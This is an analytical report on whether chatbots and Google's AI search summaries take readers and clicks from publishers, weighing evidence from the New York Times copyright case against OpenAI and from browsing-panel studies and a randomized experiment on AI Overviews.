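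An invented example shows how far the displacement rate can exceed the copying rate. About a fifth of ChatGPT messages are requests for information, so suppose that 2% of the 20 million conversations, or 400,000, contain a question about the news. Suppose also that in one in twenty of those, the user would otherwise have opened a publisher's article. Publishers then lose 20,000 visits, a displacement rate of 1,000 per million conversations, while the copying rate is still 1.2 per million. Even if each of the 24 copies had also replaced a visit, the loss would grow by only 24 visits.

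Copying doesn't always replace a visit either. If a subscriber asks for the exact wording of a sentence she read that morning, she gets a copy but the publisher loses nothing. An analyst could use the 20 million conversations to find questions about news, but like other chatbot logs, they don't show what those users would otherwise have read.

### The publishers' evidence of lost readers

PPC Land reports that the publishers' September brief cites figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. By his count, Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent back in 2015. By June 2025, Google was fetching 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI 1,500.

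The ratio shows how little traffic sites get back from the companies that crawl them, which is useful in negotiating licence fees. But it doesn't measure substitution, because companies also fetch pages to train models and build search indexes, and most of those fetches don't replace a visit. If OpenAI fetched twice as many pages for training, the ratio would rise to 3,000 to 1 without any publisher losing a reader. Cloudflare's figures also vary a lot. It put OpenAI's ratio at 1,091 to 1 in mid-2025, and its dashboard showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000 for different operators in July 2026.

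Each side has redacted the most relevant numbers. OpenAI's brief quotes the publishers' own expert on how traffic to The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis has changed since ChatGPT's launch, but redactions hide whether it rose or fell. They also hide what happened to the Daily News group's digital subscriptions and The Intercept's member contributions. In the publishers' brief, redactions hid Microsoft's figures for how often users click on links to the publishers' sites.

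Those last figures became public on 17 September. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded click-through rates 83% to 93% lower in its Copilot chatbot than in its Bing search engine for the sites of The Times and the Daily News group. A click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. If 100 appearances of a Times link in Bing brought ten visits, 100 in Copilot would bring one or two at most.

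This is the strongest behavioural evidence the publishers have made public, because it records what users did and comes from a defendant. It still lacks a counterfactual. People may take different questions to Copilot than to Bing, and a chatbot may display links in places where few people would click anyway. The drop is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it. But it applies to each link shown, so the number of lost visits also depends on how many Copilot users would otherwise have searched with Bing, which the percentages don't measure.

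To counter the publishers' evidence, OpenAI cites an analysis by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individuals to test whether people visited the publishers' sites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. For The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, he had too little individual data, so he looked at site traffic instead and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised this work but produced no estimate of their own. OpenAI's summary of the analysis gives no margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether Goldfarb could have detected, say, a 3% drop in visits.

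OpenAI also points out that The Times has passed 12 million subscribers and that Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025. These figures are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect, since both companies might have grown faster without it. Ziff Davis also wrote off $54.8 million on its health business in August 2026, as advertising revenue fell, but this isn't evidence against ChatGPT, since the write-off might have happened anyway.

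### What the executives wrote

The filing unsealed in September also quotes internal messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products, which were "largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that talking to a chatbot "has substituted" for going to the source, because the user gets the information on the AI platform. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) also reports that Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, described the alleged copying as perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

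Turley's message is worth taking seriously because he runs the product, presumably sees usage data that no outsider has, and wrote something that hurts his employer in court. Nadella's testimony carries some weight for the same reasons. Hecht's remark is a moral judgement about the copying and is not evidence of whether readers have left.

But none of the three messages gives a quantity, so they can't show whether publishers lose 2% of their visits or 30%. Turley's "largely" could mean that ChatGPT replaces most visits to news sites, or only that it meets most of the same needs. He was also partly making a forecast, and people who build a product tend to believe in its power. The publishers' lawyers chose these lines from the messages they had obtained, presumably because they were the most damaging. Still, the messages make it harder to believe that chatbots have no effect on publishers,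 and they are a good reason to look closely at Goldfarb's result.

Turley and OpenAI's lawyers could also both be right. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT doesn't substitute for an article's *protected expression*, meaning the way its author wrote it. A chatbot that gives people the facts in its own words could take many readers from a newspaper without substituting for that expression.

### Which losses count in law

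Stein has to follow the federal appeals court for his region, which ruled in 2015 that Google could scan whole books and show searchers short snippets of them. The judges accepted that a snippet might cost an author some sales, but held that such losses don't defeat fair use unless they affect the market significantly. They also held that a sale lost because the snippet supplied a fact generally doesn't count, since copyright doesn't protect facts. OpenAI relies heavily on this ruling. In its view, losing a reader who no longer needs the Dudamel article doesn't weigh against fair use, even though an economist would call it substitution.

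Suppose The Times publishes a long report on a hurricane. In *direct substitution*, a chatbot prints large parts of the report and a user reads them there. The search for verbatim copies measures how often this might happen, and so far the rate is very low. In *indirect expressive substitution*, the chatbot writes its own account of the storm without copying any sentences, and people read that instead of the report. *Market dilution* is a broader effect, in which thousands of cheap AI-written storm stories on other sites draw away readers and advertising, though nobody can say which story replaced the report.

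The dilution argument comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case brought by book authors. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered little evidence, but he wrote that AI companies will generally need to pay for training material, since their models can flood the market with competing works. The news publishers quote his suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable. According to PPC Land, the publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each, and they describe a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-generated publications. These facts show that AI articles are cheap to produce, but the harm depends on how many people read them instead of a newspaper's articles, which production costs don't measure.

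The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) rejects the dilution theory outright. It argues that training and output are separate uses, that training can't replace anything a reader would have bought because it shows nothing to the public, and that courts can judge particular outputs case by case. It also argues that outputs do an article no legal harm by sharing its genre, because nobody can own a genre. It compares a model to the young Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked and owed him nothing for her own books. The comparison works for the legal principle, but Didion could not have produced a million articles for $6,800, and Chhabria was concerned with scale.

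The publishers asked Stein to give the statement "no weight at all". PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks these cases, lists their objections that the government wrote the statement before seeing the parties' evidence and did not engage with a May 2025 US Copyright Office report on AI training. The government concedes in a footnote to the statement that the report appeared to endorse a theory similar to Chhabria's.

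Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither party but opposes most of the publishers' theories of harm. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, finds no harm from expressive substitution and none to the market for licences, which he says copyright owners can't control when the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. He calls market dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits badly with rights belonging to individual authors. However, he accepts that indirect expressive substitution "may be a cognizable market harm in appropriate circumstances". That claim is narrower than dilution, and a researcher could test it by checking whether people who read a chatbot's version of a story go on to read the original.

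The book authors can no longer use one study they had relied on as evidence of dilution in their cases, *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*. One of their expert witnesses was on the team that wrote it, and OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that the authors' lawyers had paid for it. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the authors and the researchers denied this under oath, but the authors dropped the study, and on 6 October Stein barred them from using it. OpenAI presents the funding as fact on its website. Stein's order doesn't address the funding claim and doesn't restrict other evidence of market harm.

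Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but thinks that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. ChatGPT has been able to fetch pages since 2023. It turns a question into a search query, receives links and short extracts from Bing, opens some of the pages, and writes an answer with links to its sources. OpenAI replies that it takes only facts from those pages, and that in more than 96% of the disputed instances it received just a Bing extract and never requested the page from the publisher's site.

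The foundation's distinction fits the usage evidence better than a single verdict on chatbots. Over 95% of the Times articles in the case are from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two thirds are from before 1981. A model that learned from a 1975 article will rarely replace a visit to The Times today. A chatbot that fetches and summarises this morning's report competes with it the same day. Microsoft's click-through figures concern a chatbot that displays links to news sites.

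Much may therefore depend on which side has to show what would have happened without the chatbots. The publishers argue that the defendants must prove there was no harm, because fair use is a defence. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) also reports their argument that chatbots serve the same purpose as the articles, which is to deliver news to readers. If Stein agrees about the burden of proof, gaps in the data will hurt OpenAI, and he will have to decide whether Goldfarb's analysis fills them. If he expects the publishers to show a loss, they have Microsoft's click-through figures and the executives' messages but, according to OpenAI, no estimate of how many readers ChatGPT has taken.

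Stein had not ruled on fair use by late November 2026. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and OpenAI's case timeline, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, still listed no fair use decision later that month.

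## How people's browsing changes after they start using a chatbot

Avi Goldfarb, the economist OpenAI hired, tested whether people visited the publishers' sites less after they started using ChatGPT. Several academic teams have run the same kind of test on much more of people's web browsing and published their margins of error. The teams disagree about whether chatbot users browse less.

### Comparing people who start early with people who start later

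Companies such as Comscore, which measures online audiences, reward people for installing software that records the address of every web page they open. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) describes one such company, which checks members' age and gender and keeps recruiting so that its panel resembles the US population. The records might show that someone opened ChatGPT at 9:14 and a recipe site at 9:20. They usually include the text of Google searches, because it is part of the web address, but not what the person typed into ChatGPT.

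Panel members start using chatbots at different times, and this gives researchers a comparison group. Suppose Ann starts in March and Ben in October. Between February and August, Ann's searches fall from 40 to 30 a week. Ben has no chatbot yet, and his fall from 35 to 33. Ann's change is −10 and Ben's is −2, so the estimated effect on Ann is −8 searches a week. Economists call this a *staggered* difference-in-differences design. For people who started in week *g*, the effect in a later week *t* is

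effect(*g*, *t*) = (their average change since week *g* − 1) − (the average change over the same weeks among people who start after week *t*)

Researchers repeat the calculation for every starting week, line up the results by time since adoption, and average them.

From October on, Ben can no longer serve as a comparison for Ann. Ann would also make a poor comparison for Ben, because her searches may still be falling as she learns what the chatbot can do, which would hide part of the fall in his. Older regression methods make such comparisons automatically. People who never adopt are a doubtful comparison as well, since Padilla and colleagues found that future adopters made 33 searches a week, against 8 in the panel as a whole.

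### Fewer searches and less traffic to small sites

Padilla and colleagues counted someone as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks in which they visited a chatbot. Of 74,940 regularly active panel members, 2,041 became adopters by this definition between December 2022 and December 2023. The table shows the estimated change from the 20th week after adoption onwards, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

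| Weekly count per person | Average before adoption | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches on Google and similar engines | 32.7 | −7.1 | −14.0 to −0.2 |
| Requests to all websites | 4,325 | −18 | −1,119 to +1,083 |
| Requests to the 500 largest sites | 2,928 | +349 | −588 to +1,286 |
| Requests to the smallest sites | 1,154 | −482 | −896 to −68 |
| Requests to education sites | 170 | −152 | −280 to −23 |
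| Requests to Stack Overflow | 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.3 to 0.0 |
| Requests to Wikipedia | 13.9 | −1.1 | −12.2 to +10.0 |
| Requests to Reddit | 14.4 | +12.7 | −11.1 to +36.6 |
| Advertisements loaded | 212 | −154 | −298 to −11 |

A request is a call the browser makes while loading a page, and one visit can produce many. The smallest sites are the roughly 4.5 million least-visited ones, which together received a quarter of the panel's traffic.

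After people started using a chatbot, their searches first rose by 18 a week, partly because people who use a chatbot three weeks in a row must be at their computers. Searches then returned to normal and fell only after about five months, by 22%. Searches phrased as questions fell by a third, while searches for just a website's name did not clearly drop. Padilla and colleagues think people needed the five months to learn what chatbots do well. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* suggests that Google's AI summaries may shorten this period, because people can see them without adopting a new tool.

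The 42% fall at small sites is the result that matters most for people who make websites, but it counts requests. Clicks from search results to the least-visited sites fell by only 21%, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Padilla and colleagues also can't tell whether the sites that lost traffic offered original work or thin copies of other pages, and a loss of traffic to thin copies displaces little human work.

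The sites lost much less than 42% of their traffic because few people had adopted a chatbot. The 2,041 adopters accounted for about 6% of regular members' requests to small sites. If all of them cut these requests by 42%, the sites would lose just under 3% of their traffic from the panel. Adoption has since spread far beyond 3% of users, so the total loss today could be many times larger even if each adopter behaves the same way.

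The direction of the effects is more believable than their size, as some estimates are too large to take at face value. Requests to online learning platforms fell by an estimated 124 a week, although adopters had averaged only 56 before. Because requests can't fall below zero, this implies that adopters' use would have more than doubled without chatbots. The start of a school year might explain some of that, but a few very heavy users probably explain more, since the standard deviation of this count was ten times its average. The estimated fall in advertisements has the same problem. It came almost entirely from the third of adopters who visited shopping sites most, who saw an estimated 561 fewer advertisements a week, more than their earlier average of 365.

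The interval for Wikipedia's result includes a loss of most of its traffic from these users, so the result doesn't show that Wikipedia was unaffected, as people often assume. Publishers can also learn little about news from the results, because Padilla and colleagues used visits to email, shopping and news sites to measure how active someone was online. They included news because chatbots in 2023 mostly had no access to current events.

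### Less searching and more games

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, followed home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024 and used 42,886 households in their main calculations. They predicted whether each household would adopt generative AI from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, instead of comparing early with late adopters.

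The researchers first rated websites by how far ChatGPT could compete with them. For each of the 160,000 most visited sites, a language model read the owner's description of the site and listed five things that households do there. A second prompt asked whether ChatGPT could do or help with each of the five. Facebook scored 0 out of 5, YouTube 1, Amazon 2, Google 3, Reddit 4 and Wikipedia 5. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites scoring 4 or 5, which averaged 10.7%. The scores measure how much a site's uses overlap with what ChatGPT can do, not whether people stopped using the site. For example, Reddit scored 4, but Padilla and colleagues found no fall in its traffic.

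Exposure serves as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects who adopts ChatGPT but, by assumption, has no other effect on how browsing changes later. Households one unit higher on the logarithm of exposure were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew by about 2.9% more between 2022 and 2024. If ChatGPT caused all of that extra growth, its effect on the households that adopted is

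0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

on a logarithmic scale, or about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing as without it. The 95% interval runs from 1.1 times to 18 times.

Adoption lowered the share of browsing time spent on search sites by 18 percentage points and on news sites by 4, and raised the share spent on games by 10. Time on sites that Blank and colleagues class as productive, such as those for education, job hunting and shopping, rose by an estimated 1%, but the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly two thirds to almost a tripling. In an earlier draft, from November 2025, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) reported that productive activity fell. Productive time includes time spent in ChatGPT itself, so people could be reading fewer pages written by other people even if the total did not change.

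The weak point is the division by 0.019, which multiplies any error in the leisure figure by about 50. Many of the sites with high scores are school sites, such as Edgenuity and Quizlet. A teenager who used them in 2021 and left school by 2024 would probably have more time for games with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues adjust for income, age, city and the broad types of site that a household visited, and find that more and less exposed households followed similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release. This makes a large hidden difference unlikely, but a 3% difference in growth would be enough to produce the whole result.

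### How browsing time becomes a gain of 76% to 176%

Blank and colleagues could see how long people spent online but not what they got done, so they estimated the gain in efficiency with a model of how households divide their time. The model required knowing how people normally split extra time online between leisure and productive browsing. To measure this, they used rainy periods, when people browse more for reasons unrelated to AI. When rain raised total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.374% and productive browsing by 0.931%, a ratio of 0.68.

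Leisure browsing among adopters rose by 1.512 on the log scale. Productive browsing should then have risen by 0.68 × 1.512 ≈ 1.02, but it rose by only 0.011. Blank and colleagues attribute the gap of about 1.01 to ChatGPT making productive tasks faster. On that interpretation, converting from logs implies that productive tasks became 2.76 times as efficient, a gain of 176%. This assumes that ChatGPT does not make leisure activities more efficient. If leisure activities gain up to half as much efficiency as productive ones, the estimated gain falls to 76%.

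These percentages do not mean that tasks go about twice as fast. They are "scaled" gains:

scaled gain = (1 + δ)^(1 − η) − 1

Here δ is the actual gain in efficiency, and η describes how much more people do when a task gets quicker. Because people do more in the model, the time they spend falls much less than speed rises. At the value of η behind the 76% figure, a 1% gain in speed cuts time by at most 0.16%. Solving the formula for δ implies that tasks become about 32 times as fast at the low end of the range and about 520 times as fast at the high end.

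Blank and colleagues compare their range with gains of 25% to 56% in workplace experiments, but those experiments measured actual speed. People don't finish homework and tax questions 32 times faster on average, so the model or the leisure estimate it uses must be far off. Other values they consider for the model give scaled gains as low as 1%. The calculation therefore adds little to the finding that adopters spent less of their time on search and news.

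### Why another team found more browsing

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, also used Comscore data, covering 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. The number of different websites these people visited rose immediately and stayed higher for the 12 weeks of the study, though the gain shrank. Their searches rose briefly and then declined. In a second group of 226 Chrome users, recruited from May 2025, browsing sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine reached 21 sites on average, compared with 17 for sessions with only a search engine and about 6 for sessions with only a chatbot. The researchers conclude that chatbots so far complement search.

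The length of the follow-up explains most of the difference in searches. Gholami and colleagues stopped at week 12, and the fall that Padilla and colleagues found begins around week 20. The years covered probably don't explain the disagreement, because the periods of the two Comscore studies overlap. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, also found both an early rise and a later fall in the same households between October 2024 and July 2025. Their 1,008 adopting households made 8.8 more searches a week in the first four weeks, but 13.8 fewer (a 39% drop) by weeks 20 to 30.

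The outcomes measured also differ. A person might go from opening ten pages on each of 20 sites to opening six pages on each of 25 sites. They would visit more sites but open 150 pages instead of 200. Counting sites would make the chatbot look like a complement to browsing, and counting pages would make it look like a substitute.

The choice of comparison group seems to matter less. Gholami and colleagues used an older kind of regression, which can compare new chatbot users with people who had already started using one. But when Padilla and colleagues tried that method on their own data, they got largely the same results.

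How often chatbots appear to send people to other sites depends on which visits researchers count. In the Chrome group, 70% of chatbot queries were followed by a visit elsewhere within five minutes, compared with 64% of the same people's searches. Shi and colleagues counted only visits that began with a link in the chatbot, and found one in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The first measure also counts a user returning to the essay she was writing, so the second is the better guide to what websites gain from chatbots.

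Even the second measure somewhat exaggerates the gap. Shi and colleagues recorded 168,111 such visits in 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, or about 0.41 per session, compared with 0.51 per Google query. Apparently a few sessions lead to many page visits, while most lead to none. Sites that rely on advertising get a much smaller share of these visits than of visits from Google.

### When a new project brings both the chatbot and the browsing

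People may start using a chatbot because something else in their life has changed. Suppose Maria makes 30 searches a week. In March she begins a thesis, starts making 50 searches a week and opens ChatGPT for the first time. In July she hands in the thesis and returns to 30. Her searches rise when she starts using ChatGPT and later fall, although ChatGPT caused neither change.

Comparing Maria with people who adopt later accounts for things that affect everyone, such as holidays, but not for her thesis. Looking at the months before March doesn't help either, because nothing unusual happened then. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that people may adopt chatbots just when they face complex tasks. The rise they found in the number of sites visited is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make people browse more widely.

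The later fall in searches is harder to explain in this way, because it goes below the level before adoption. Maria would show such a fall only if she had started the thesis before she tried ChatGPT. The data would then compare her final 30 searches with the 50 she made while working on the thesis, and show a false drop of 40%. But her searches would also have risen in the weeks before adoption, and researchers can look for that. Neither Padilla and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues found a clear rise, though with one or two thousand adopters they could miss a modest one. Padilla and colleagues also gave people random adoption dates and found no effect, which makes it unlikely that a general trend in the panel produced the result. This test can't show whether people adopted ChatGPT during a busy period like Maria's thesis.

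A better check is a change that users did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT's web search. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used only Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose. Conventional searches did not change on average, but they fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, in households that had searched little before. Heavier searchers showed no clear change.

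The fall among light searchers is suspiciously large. These households added only 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, about one every nine weeks, so each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches to account for the fall. Web search in ChatGPT may have made their existing sessions more useful, or people may have moved to ChatGPT on their phones. Gemini users, who were already using a Google product, may also have been changing their searches for other reasons. The test measures the effect of adding web search to a chatbot that people already had, which is probably smaller than the effect of getting a chatbot.

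### What the panels miss

All the Comscore studies described here cover computers, not phones. Someone who has used ChatGPT on her phone for months counts as a non-adopter until she opens it on her laptop. If many people do this, the comparison group includes people who have already changed their habits, and the studies understate the effect. If people who adopt a chatbot also move their ordinary searches to their phones, the studies overstate it. Pew Research Center's browsing data on 900 Americans also leave out mobile apps and any device that Pew doesn't track.

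Work computers are mostly missing too. Blank and colleagues removed the machines that Comscore labels as work-owned because they wanted to study life at home. Their results therefore omit office workers who stop consulting a trade publication, as well as those who open more reports because ChatGPT pointed them there.

None of these records show what people read inside the chatbot. If ChatGPT fetches and summarises a newspaper article, the panel records a visit to ChatGPT and none to the newspaper's site. It records the same thing if ChatGPT answers a question the user would not otherwise have looked up.

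## Search summaries and visits to publishers

Google's AI Overviews answer a question at the top of the results page, so people may never open the pages that the answer draws on. Researchers can measure this effect more easily than a chatbot's, because software on a person's computer can remove the summary without changing the rest of the page. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University did this for a randomly chosen group of people. Their experiment gives the best available estimate of how many visits websites lose because of the summaries.

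### Hiding the summary at random

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study. Agarwal and Sen dropped 19 others who, PPC Land reports, rated search quality for Google.

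Every participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. Agarwal and Sen then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, the extension left Google unchanged. For 374, it removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For the remaining 295, it opened every search in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search.

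The researchers could tell which searches would have shown a summary even in the group that never saw one. About 41% of searches did. On those searches the two main groups behaved very differently:

| Searches for which Google produced a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no organic click | 73% | 54% |

An organic click is a click on an unpaid link to another website. Newspapers and regulators now quote the fall in organic clicks from 0.62 to 0.37 as 39.8%. Zero-click searches rose from 54% to 73%, which is a 34.5% increase, or 19 more in every hundred searches. The extension changed nothing on the other 59% of searches, and the two groups clicked about equally often there, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group simply being people who click more.

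The 38% and 33% figures that also circulate come from the April 2026 draft of the same paper. The June revision has 39.8% and 34.5%, and Agarwal (2026) gave these revised figures when presenting *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* at a seminar in July.

The experiment found no sign that Google loses advertising clicks when websites lose visits. People clicked on an advertisement in about two of every hundred of these searches, with or without a summary, so rarely that the experiment could have missed a modest change.

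Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of all summaries. In the April draft, hiding a summary at the top raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google chooses the position and may place summaries lower for searches where people want a website anyway, so these results don't show that moving every summary down the page would solve the problem for publishers.

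Informational searches, such as a question about a medicine, made up 71% of the total, and hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks to each. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, but they had far fewer of those searches. The effect was larger for people over 37, at 0.32 clicks per search, than for younger people, at 0.18. Participants were 38 on average, younger than American adults as a whole, so the effect in the general population may be somewhat larger.

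People in AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people using ordinary Google. This comparison is much weaker because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked AI Mode best. People forced to use AI Mode for every search, even to find their bank's login page, may also behave differently from people who choose it.

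### What users gained

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked people to rate their satisfaction with Google, the information quality and how easily they found information. Both main groups averaged about 4 out of 5 on all three. Over 95% of people said they had noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure. The researchers conclude that summaries take traffic from publishers without improving the user's experience.

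The survey supports only part of that. Overall ratings of Google probably reflect years of habit, and someone who saves twenty seconds on some searches may not rate Google any higher two weeks later. People who saw a summary clicked less, presumably because many already had what they needed. The survey does make it unlikely that summaries help people enough for them to miss the summaries once they are gone.

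Google has argued that the visits websites lose are the least valuable ones. Reid (2025), Google's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that average click quality had risen, meaning that fewer people quickly returned to the results page. If summaries mainly prevented visits of a few seconds, the group without summaries should have made more such visits. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people in each group pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. They found no difference on any of the three measures, so the visits that summaries prevented were probably about as good as the ones that remained.

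### From one search to a publisher's whole traffic

The 39.8% applies only to searches that show a summary. If those searches would otherwise bring about as many clicks as the rest, then

loss across all searches = share of searches showing a summary × 39.8%

| Share of searches showing a summary | Where the share comes from | Loss across all searches |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Pew's panel, March 2025 | 7% |
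| 41% | Agarwal and Sen's participants, early 2026 | 16% |
| 67% | A set of test queries that Agarwal and Sen cite | 27% |

The 16% in the middle row falls between two estimates based on the April draft. Over all searches, people who saw summaries made 0.52 organic clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people who didn't. Among people who stayed for the whole two weeks, those with summaries made about 51 organic clicks each and those without made about 60, a difference of roughly 15%. Both comparisons include some chance variation in searches that never had a summary.

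A publisher's total traffic falls by much less, because most of it doesn't come from search. According to Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of publishers' websites, search brought 21% of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2025. A site with 1,000 pageviews, 210 of them from search, would lose 16% of the 210, or 34 pageviews, which is 3.4% of the total. The true figure could be higher, since a reader who arrives from Google may open a second article. It could also be lower, since Chartbeat counts Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, as search, and the experiment didn't cover Discover.

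These calculations also treat all websites alike, though the clicks in the experiment went to shops, forums and Wikipedia as well as newspapers. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 5% of the links in ordinary search results led to news sites.

People often look up things like a spelling or a football score without opening a page, so not every zero-click search is a visit lost to AI. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to the open web. In the experiment's April draft, 60% of all searches ended without an organic click when Google showed summaries, and 50% did when the extension hid them. So about five in six of the zero-click searches in the experiment would have ended without a click anyway.

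### Why searches with summaries are different

Before the experiment, the best-known evidence came from Pew's data on how 900 American adults browsed the web in March 2025. The click rate was 8% on pages with a summary and 15% on pages without one. People clicked on a source cited inside the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without. Leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending the session.

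However, searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "why". Someone who types "facebook" wants a website and will nearly always click, while someone who types "how many ounces in a pound" wants a number and may not need to. So some of the gap in clicks would exist even if Google had never introduced summaries.

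Pew's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* tries to remove this difference statistically by controlling for the length of the search, question words, whether the search contains a noun and a verb, and how often each person tends to click. For short searches, the odds of a click were still about half as high with a summary, which would turn a 15% chance into roughly 8%. The gap narrowed as searches got longer. But two questions of the same length can differ greatly in how easily a sentence can answer them.

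Agarwal and Sen's April draft makes it possible to see how far such a comparison goes wrong. Here is the share of searches with at least one organic click:

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for which Google produced a summary | 28% | 46% |
| All other searches | 50% | 53% |

Pew could only compare the two numbers in the first column, which differ by 22 percentage points. The experiment compares the two numbers in the first row, which differ by 18. A comparison like Pew's would therefore have overstated the effect by about a fifth among these participants. This error is small, which suggests that Pew's result was closer to the truth than its critics thought.

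Pew's click rates are much lower than the experiment's in both columns, probably because of how Pew recorded clicks. It looked only at the next page someone opened after each visit to a results page. It also had to rerun every search in April to see what the results page had contained. If a link had dropped out of the results by then, a click on it in March would have counted as leaving Google for some other site. Some searches must also have gained or lost a summary between March and April.

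A Google spokesperson told MediaPost that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set" that didn't represent search traffic. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, questioned the sample size, but with almost 69,000 searches, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 15%. The delay in collecting the results pages is a more serious weakness, though it doesn't obviously bias the result in either direction.

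Reid claims more broadly that total organic clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" from 2024 to 2025 because people were searching more, but her post gives no figures. Even if she is right, summaries could still have reduced the number of clicks websites would otherwise have received. For example, if 100 searches bring 64 clicks one year and 123 searches bring 64 the next, total clicks are unchanged but clicks per search have fallen.

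It matters, then, whether the summaries make people search more. Agarwal and Sen found that people with summaries made 98 searches over the two weeks and people without them made about 93. The 95% interval for the effect of hiding summaries runs from 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the experiment can't rule out that summaries increase searching considerably. It also can't show whether summaries have gradually led people to ask Google more questions, since two weeks without them would hardly undo that habit.

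Marketing firms have reported larger losses than the experiment found. PPC Land reports that Seer Interactive followed 42 client organisations and found that, on searches with summaries, the share of people clicking on organic results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Clicks on advertisements fell by 68% on the same searches. The experiment found no effect on advertisements, so something besides summaries probably lowered Seer's figures. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, a 2026 study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, has a better comparison group. It compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, and it also points to a loss of visits.

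### Publishers' traffic records

Publishers have recorded falls far larger than 16%. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that pageviews from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, and those from Discover by 16%. Chartbeat also measured more than 2,500 news sites a month earlier for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, and found falls of 33% for Search and 21% for Discover, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The figures agree well, but both sets come from Chartbeat's software, so they don't confirm each other independently.

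Small publishers lost the largest share of their search referrals. Chartbeat reports that these referrals fell by 22% at publishers with more than 100,000 pageviews a day, by 47% at those with 10,000 to 100,000, and by 60% at those with 1,000 to 10,000. Chartbeat's chart labels these as year-on-year changes, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which had the data first, describes them as falls over two years. A 60% loss over two years averages 37% a year. Readers can go directly to a large newspaper they know by name, which may explain part of the pattern. Google's changes to its ranking of websites could also have hurt small sites more.

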